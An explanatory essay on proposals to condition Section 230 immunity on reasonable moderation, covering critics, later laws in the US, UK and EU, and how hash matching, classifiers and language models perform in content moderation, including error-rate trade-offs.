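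Citron concedes that the 2017 proposal would end early dismissals. Plaintiffs would dispute whether the service had behaved reasonably, both sides would gather evidence and hire experts, and a jury would decide. Companies might pay to settle weak claims. She suggests that judges could instead decide early whether the service had behaved reasonably, after limited fact-finding, as they do when a defendant disputes a court's power over it. But she is not sure that the constitutional right to a jury allows this. Otherwise she accepts the expense and says that the present rule already burdens victims.

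The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, rejects a duty altogether. *Circumventing Section 230* (Duffield, 2021) mainly addresses lawsuits like Herrick's, but also criticizes the proposals for "reasonable moderation" that grew out of them. Duffield argues that being able to moderate should not oblige a platform to do so. Even with an error rate below one percent, a platform that reviews billions of messages a day would wrongly flag millions. Well before enforcement is perfect, making it stricter harms lawful users more than it helps anyone else.

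Citron and Wittes could accept nearly all of this, because a reasonableness test is supposed to stop at that point. But Duffield would let the company decide where that point is, while Citron and Wittes would let a jury review the company's decision.

They also have support from the International Center for Law and Economics, which usually prefers light regulation. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2021), Geoffrey Manne, Kristian Stout and Ben Sperry argue on economic grounds that responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, which is sometimes the platform. They would also make (c)(1)'s protection depend on taking reasonable steps, but with procedural limits to keep out weak suits, which partly answers Goldman's objection.

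### How the authors changed their minds

In 2020 Citron and the law professor Mary Anne Franks reviewed a range of reforms, including the reasonable-steps condition and a proposal to limit (c)(1) to speech instead of all "information". By 2023 Citron had decided that the 2017 version was too open-ended. She writes that she and Wittes "did not grapple with" the uncertainty it would create, and that FOSTA had since shown how companies react to uncertainty. The Supreme Court had overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and she feared that a clumsy law would lead services to remove information about reproductive health.

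Her revised plan has two parts. One is a bad-actor exclusion that combines both ideas from *Platform Justice*. It covers sites that deliberately attract abusive posts, or choose to leave them online, if the sites "know or have reason to believe" that the posts amount to stalking, harassment or a violation of intimate privacy. "Reason to believe" is easier for a plaintiff to prove than actual knowledge, which is Stone's standard, so a site would gain less by not reading complaints.

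The other part replaces the "unguided duty of care" with specific steps, and applies only to claims about intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. To keep the shield in such cases, a service would have to:

- give people a way to report abuse;
- have a process for dealing with the reports;
- try to stop the abuse from recurring;
- keep logs that help victims identify their abusers;
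- remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone has posted without the subject's consent;
- remove content that a court has ruled unlawful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, or another expert agency could fill in the details and update them. Citron admits that services might still take down lawful posts because somebody complained, and calls this "a risk worth taking". In preliminary experiments she ran with Jonathon Penney and Alexis Shore, participants were more willing to express themselves intimately after learning of measures to protect their privacy. She takes this as a sign that the duty could increase speech overall. However, stated willingness in an experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave under a new law.

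Citron's plan revives much of the piecemeal approach that she and Jurecic had criticized. The 2023 duty leaves out terrorist groups' use of platforms and violations of election law, two of the gaps they had found in FOSTA. The agency could update the duty but not extend it to new subjects. Citron also says she would support bills that simply add civil rights and stalking laws to the list of exceptions. Unlike FOSTA, though, her plan tells companies what to do, which answers the paper's objection to vague wording.

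Jurecic became more cautious about liability. She told the Brookings panel that Section 230 is "an extremely sensitive dial", and that careless changes can hurt the vulnerable groups that already suffer most from online abuse. In her 2022 Brookings study, she puts transparency and researchers' access to platform data first, so that legislators know more about what platforms do before changing their incentives. This approach avoids D'Adamo's objection to laws that work through fear of lawsuits, but it gives someone in Herrick's position no legal claim to bring.

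### The law in late 2026

Congress has adopted none of the three amendments, so (c)(1) still has no reasonableness condition. Introducing Citron at the Brookings panel, Wittes described their joint proposal as one that Congress "has not given an acronym to and stuck in a bill". The first version of the EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill on child sexual abuse material that never became law, included a similar condition for that subject. According to Armijo, it would have protected companies that had "implemented reasonable measures" against child exploitation.

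In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal Section 230 entirely two years after enactment. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Repeal without a replacement would leave courts to decide again when a platform is liable for its users' posts, the question that divided the judges in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases.

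Congress has imposed one of the duties Citron proposed without amending Section 230. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the act gives victims no new right to sue a platform that ignores it. Platforms are not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, so they have little reason to refuse a doubtful request. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, of which Citron is vice president, welcomed the criminal provision but warned that people could misuse the removal process.

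In 2023 Citron likened her proposal to Britain's Online Safety Bill, which became law that October. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services to assess the risk of illegal content and to run proportionate systems for dealing with it. As in Citron's plan, the burden varies with a service's size and risks. But the duty is not a condition of immunity, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, decides whether a service has met it, rather than a jury. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Official codes describe the steps to take, which gives companies more guidance than the 2017 proposal would have.

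## Automated moderation and the safeguards the authors proposed

Companies had changed how they moderated well before any of these laws took effect. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Germany acted on the European threat of penalties by passing its Network Enforcement Act. From January 2018, the act required large networks to remove plainly unlawful posts within a day of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million.

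Citron and Jurecic attribute the turn to automated moderation largely to this pressure. They do not oppose automation as such, and they point out that the drafters of Section 230 wanted services like Prodigy to be free to filter. They worry about a habit that the computer scientist Ed Felten noticed in hard policy debates, where lawyers tend to propose technical solutions and technologists tend to propose legal ones. They think companies should work out how much lawful speech a tool will suppress before relying on it, and the amount depends heavily on the kind of tool.

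### Matching known files

Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already reviewed. A reviewer confirms that an image breaks the law or a platform's rules, and software converts the image to a hash, a string of numbers that identifies it. The platform computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with the stored list. If it finds a match, it can block the upload before anyone sees it.

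Citron and Jurecic quote a definition of hashing in which identical files receive identical hashes. This describes exact matching, which fails if even one pixel changes, because the altered file receives a different hash. PhotoDNA, the system they go on to praise, can also match altered copies. Microsoft developed it with the computer scientist Hany Farid. It converts an image to a standard size without colour, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes within each part as a set of numbers. Two images match if their numbers are close enough, so the system can still recognise a resized or recompressed copy. The operator has to choose how close they must be, and too loose a setting will match pictures that are merely similar.

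Copies with larger changes can still get through. In 2019 a terrorist used Facebook to stream an attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook then added the video's hash to its database. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2023) recounts how users evaded the filter for days by uploading altered copies.

Citron and Jurecic trust this technique most for images of child sexual abuse. Such an image is illegal regardless of who posts it or what the caption says, so software does not need to understand the context. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, also controls the database they describe, and its experts decide what to include.

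Citron and Jurecic are nearly as hopeful about Facebook's programme for intimate images posted without consent. Facebook had banned these images since 2014, but abusers reposted them as fast as the company took them down. From April 2017, a trained employee reviewed each reported image, and if it broke the rules, Facebook hashed it and blocked further copies on all the platforms it owned. Human review matters more here than with child abuse images, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject agreed to its publication, and someone might report an image just because they dislike it. Facebook therefore worked with victims' organizations to train its reviewers.

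The programme's main limit in 2018 was that it covered only Facebook's own services. Citron and Jurecic hoped that others would adopt the method, and others have since done so. Since December 2021, StopNCII, a British-run service, has let people hash an intimate image on their own device and share only the hash with participating companies.

### Scoring new posts

Platforms use classifiers to assess new material, such as a threat somebody has just typed, which a hash cannot identify. A classifier is a trained model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. People first label thousands of examples as permitted or prohibited, and the model learns which features go with each label. It then gives every new post a score. The company sets thresholds for these scores. It might automatically remove posts with very high scores, send those in the middle to a human reviewer and leave the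 rest alone.

Automated moderation is poorly suited to hate speech. Citron and Jurecic cite research showing that classifiers at the time could not tell hateful statements from jokes, sarcasm or rebuttals that quote them. The models also reproduced biases in their training data and were less accurate on language used by women and African Americans. An overall accuracy figure can hide this disparity, since wrongful removals may affect one group far more than another.

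The same research found many more false positives (permitted posts wrongly flagged) than false negatives (prohibited posts missed). Citron and Jurecic attribute this to missing context, but the rarity of hate speech has the same effect. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 1 percent are hateful. With a loose threshold, the classifier catches 90 percent of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. With a strict threshold, it catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

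| Invented example | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 15% | About 55% |

A classifier that catches nine in ten hateful posts is therefore wrong about most of the posts it flags, because permitted posts far outnumber hateful ones. The strict threshold cuts wrongful flags by nine-tenths but misses four times as much hate speech. If 10 percent of posts were hateful, as they might be in an extremist forum, about two-thirds of the flags would be right even at the loose threshold.

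The legal scholar and technologist Paul Ohm anticipated part of this in 2010, in a passage that Citron and Jurecic quote at length. He wrote that music and pornography are shared as large files that software can fingerprint, while online harassment often consists of short pieces of text that a person has to judge.

### Terrorist content and the 99 percent

Both techniques have difficulty with terrorist material. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for it, but each company kept its own definition of what belonged there. One banned content that "celebrates terrorist attacks", while another's rule dealt with threats of violence. Whether a video is propaganda or evidence may also depend on which account posts it. The machine-learning systems that YouTube introduced in August 2017 to remove terrorist propaganda deleted videos that journalists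 and activists had gathered to document war crimes in Syria.

Classifiers made that mistake, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of hash matching. But a database can spread such a mistake if a company hashes a wrongly removed video and other companies rely on the entry.

Citron and Jurecic also fear what Citron calls censorship creep, the spread of a narrow filtering system to other kinds of speech. Because terrorist content has no settled definition, a government could press companies to add videos of political protests to the database. They cite a British security minister who wanted platforms to block "unsavoury" material even if it was legal. He said this in 2014, more than two years before the database existed, so the remark is evidence that a government wanted broader filtering, but not that the database was used that way.

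"Platform Justice" gives the wrong figure for how well the filters worked. It cites Mark Zuckerberg's House testimony for the claim that more than 99 percent of extremist and terrorist content "is blocked before ever appearing". In the U.S. Congress transcript, Zuckerberg tells Representative Susan Brooks that Facebook's systems identified 99 percent of "the ISIS and al-Qaida content that we take down" before anyone flagged it. The transcript of the previous day's Senate hearing has almost the same wording. The misreading may come from a looser statement elsewhere in the House hearing, where the Counter Extremism Project's *99% Removed?* quotes him as applying the 99 percent figure to such content "in our system".

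If Facebook hosted 1,000 ISIS posts and removed 500, 495 of which software had found, it could truthfully report that software found 99 percent of the posts it removed, while half the posts stayed up. Brooks told Zuckerberg that an ISIS execution video had turned up on Facebook less than two weeks earlier. Christopher Meserole of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Times (2018) that of the 1.9 million pieces of terrorist content Facebook removed in early 2018, 600,000 were old posts it had only just discovered. Facebook had therefore not blocked those posts before they appeared.

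Meserole added that the figure also leaves out false positives, noting that a medical test that flags every patient will find every cancer. Citron and Jurecic acknowledge that the public did not know Facebook's error rates, but they also say that "all signs suggest" Facebook had fully automated the removal of terrorist content. Zuckerberg, however, described a counterterrorism team of 200 people and systems that flagged material for staff to take down.

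Software found only 38 percent of the hate speech that Facebook removed in the same quarter. Zuckerberg told the Senate that it might take five to ten years to build tools that could handle the nuances.

### Due process without a government

Citron and Jurecic ask companies to commit to technological due process, Citron's set of safeguards for automated decisions. Before automating a rule, a company should estimate how much permitted speech the system will remove and whether it can reduce that amount. If false positives are bound to be excessive, as with hate speech, software should only select posts for people to review. Human review is a safeguard only if the company pays for enough of it. In the invented example, the loose threshold would give reviewers 58,500 posts, which would take nearly 490 hours at 30 seconds each.

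For newsworthy material, Citron and Jurecic suggest that companies hire or consult ombudsmen, the public editors who represent readers' interests at news organizations. An ombudsman could check what goes into a hash database and oversee the use of classifiers, and might have objected to the loss of the Syrian videos. They do not say whether companies would have to follow the ombudsman's advice. They also propose that companies explain clearly what they ban and why, notify users whose posts they remove or block, and give them "a meaningful chance to challenge the decision".

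Citron designed these safeguards for government agencies, which the Constitution bars from depriving people of liberty or property without fair procedures. Someone who loses a state benefit because of a software error can ask a court to enforce the right to those procedures. Facebook users have no such right against the company, and Section 230 blocks many suits over removed posts. Facebook can also withdraw a voluntary promise of safeguards when keeping it becomes expensive.

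Agencies usually also have to consult the public before adopting binding rules, and Citron's 2008 article covered rulemaking as well as individual decisions. In "Platform Justice," Citron and Jurecic ask companies to explain their rules but do not ask them to consult anyone.

### Individual appeals or system design

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks reformers have put too much faith in notice and appeal. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that reviewing decisions one at a time, as a court would, produces "accountability theatre", because the important choices come earlier, when a company designs its tools and decides which errors to tolerate. In the invented example, a successful appeal restores one of 49,500 wrongly flagged posts but does not change the threshold. Douek proposes that companies file annual moderation plans and compliance reports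 and submit to audits, with a government agency overseeing them. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarizes her advice as learning from administrative law instead of judicial process.

Klonick replies that the scholars Douek criticizes had always described moderation as a complex system, and that Douek's "standard picture" of their work rests on eight publications chosen without explanation. Klonick agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, but argues that they are part of the system and that dismissing them could undo protections users' advocates fought hard to win. More reporting may also produce more theatre, since factory research has found that workers get better at hiding what they do when they are watched more closely. Klonick is most concerned about the agency, which would enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on people's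 speech.

Douek's criticism applies to only part of *Platform Justice*. She distrusts remedies such as notice and appeal, but estimating errors before deployment is a decision about system design. However, nobody outside the company can check whether it has made the estimate honestly. An audit would help, though Klonick's objection to having a government agency do it would remain.

### What companies must do now

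The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, makes several of these safeguards compulsory. A platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the user why and whether it used automation. Except on the smallest platforms, the user has at least six months to complain, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Citron and Jurecic mention appeals only for users whose posts come down, which is surprising given Citron's long concern with victims.

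Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database. In its first 100 days, in 2023, the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted about 353 million of them. Nobody can examine that many decisions individually, which supports Douek's point. The act also partly resembles her approach, requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to free expression, and to pay for independent audits. However, legal duties do not guarantee useful appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or submit evidence.

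In the United States these safeguards remain largely voluntary, and a company can change its approach quickly, as Meta, Facebook's owner, did in January 2025. Meta announced that its software would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It would also require more confidence before removing a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. A few months later, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, along with a small rise in bullying and violent content on Facebook. These results illustrate the trade-off in setting thresholds, and Meta itself chose both the old balance and the new one.

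Language models have weakened the paper's technical case against automating decisions about hate speech. A current model can process a written policy and a whole conversation, and it handles sarcasm and quotation far better than 2018 classifiers did. But in 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania ran about 1.3 million constructed sentences through seven moderation systems, most of them based on language models, and found that the systems often rated the same sentence differently. The differences were larger for some social groups than for others. Switching models may therefore change what speech a company allows, even if its written rules stay the same.

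### Would liability mean more filtering?

Citron and Jurecic leave open whether their amendments would push companies to automate more, but there are good reasons to think they would. Under the reasonable-steps condition, a company might have to persuade a jury that it did enough about unlawful posts, and a filter is easy to present as evidence. A company without one would also look careless once its competitors used them. Because Section 230(c)(2) would still protect good-faith removals, a company could lose its immunity by missing a post but would usually face no liability for removing one wrongly. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, warns that newer automated techniques increase the risks to free speech and privacy and make platforms less accountable.

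More filtering does not necessarily reduce speech overall. In *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, Citron and Penney (2024) argue that abuse silences its targets, so leaving it up also suppresses speech. They describe "Joan", whom a blackmailer secretly filmed in a hotel bathroom. The blackmailer posted the video on pornography sites and sent it to her colleagues, and she closed her Facebook and LinkedIn accounts. PornHub removed the video when she complained, but it kept reappearing, and PornHub eventually stopped answering her. Citron and Penney also cite a 2016 report in which 41 percent of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid harassment, compared with 33 percent of men the same age.

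This evidence is stronger on the harm abuse does than on whether removing it brings people back. It also supports hash matching better than classifiers. Hash matching could have stopped many of the reposts in Joan's case with little effect on anyone else's speech, but the threats and insults that make people censor themselves are mostly new text, which a platform can find automatically only with a classifier.

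Much therefore depends on which material the law covers. While Citron and Jurecic were finishing their paper, Senator Mark Warner's office proposed making platforms liable if they let users repost content that a victim had already proved unlawful in court. A company could comply by matching hashes, as it can with the Take It Down Act's requirement to look for identical copies. But the reasonable-steps condition covers every unlawful use, including threats and defamation that no court has yet considered. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the proposed text of (c)(1) does not forbid governments to impose a general duty to monitor users' posts. It also does not specify whether a jury should consider the lawful posts a company removed when deciding if its steps were reasonable.
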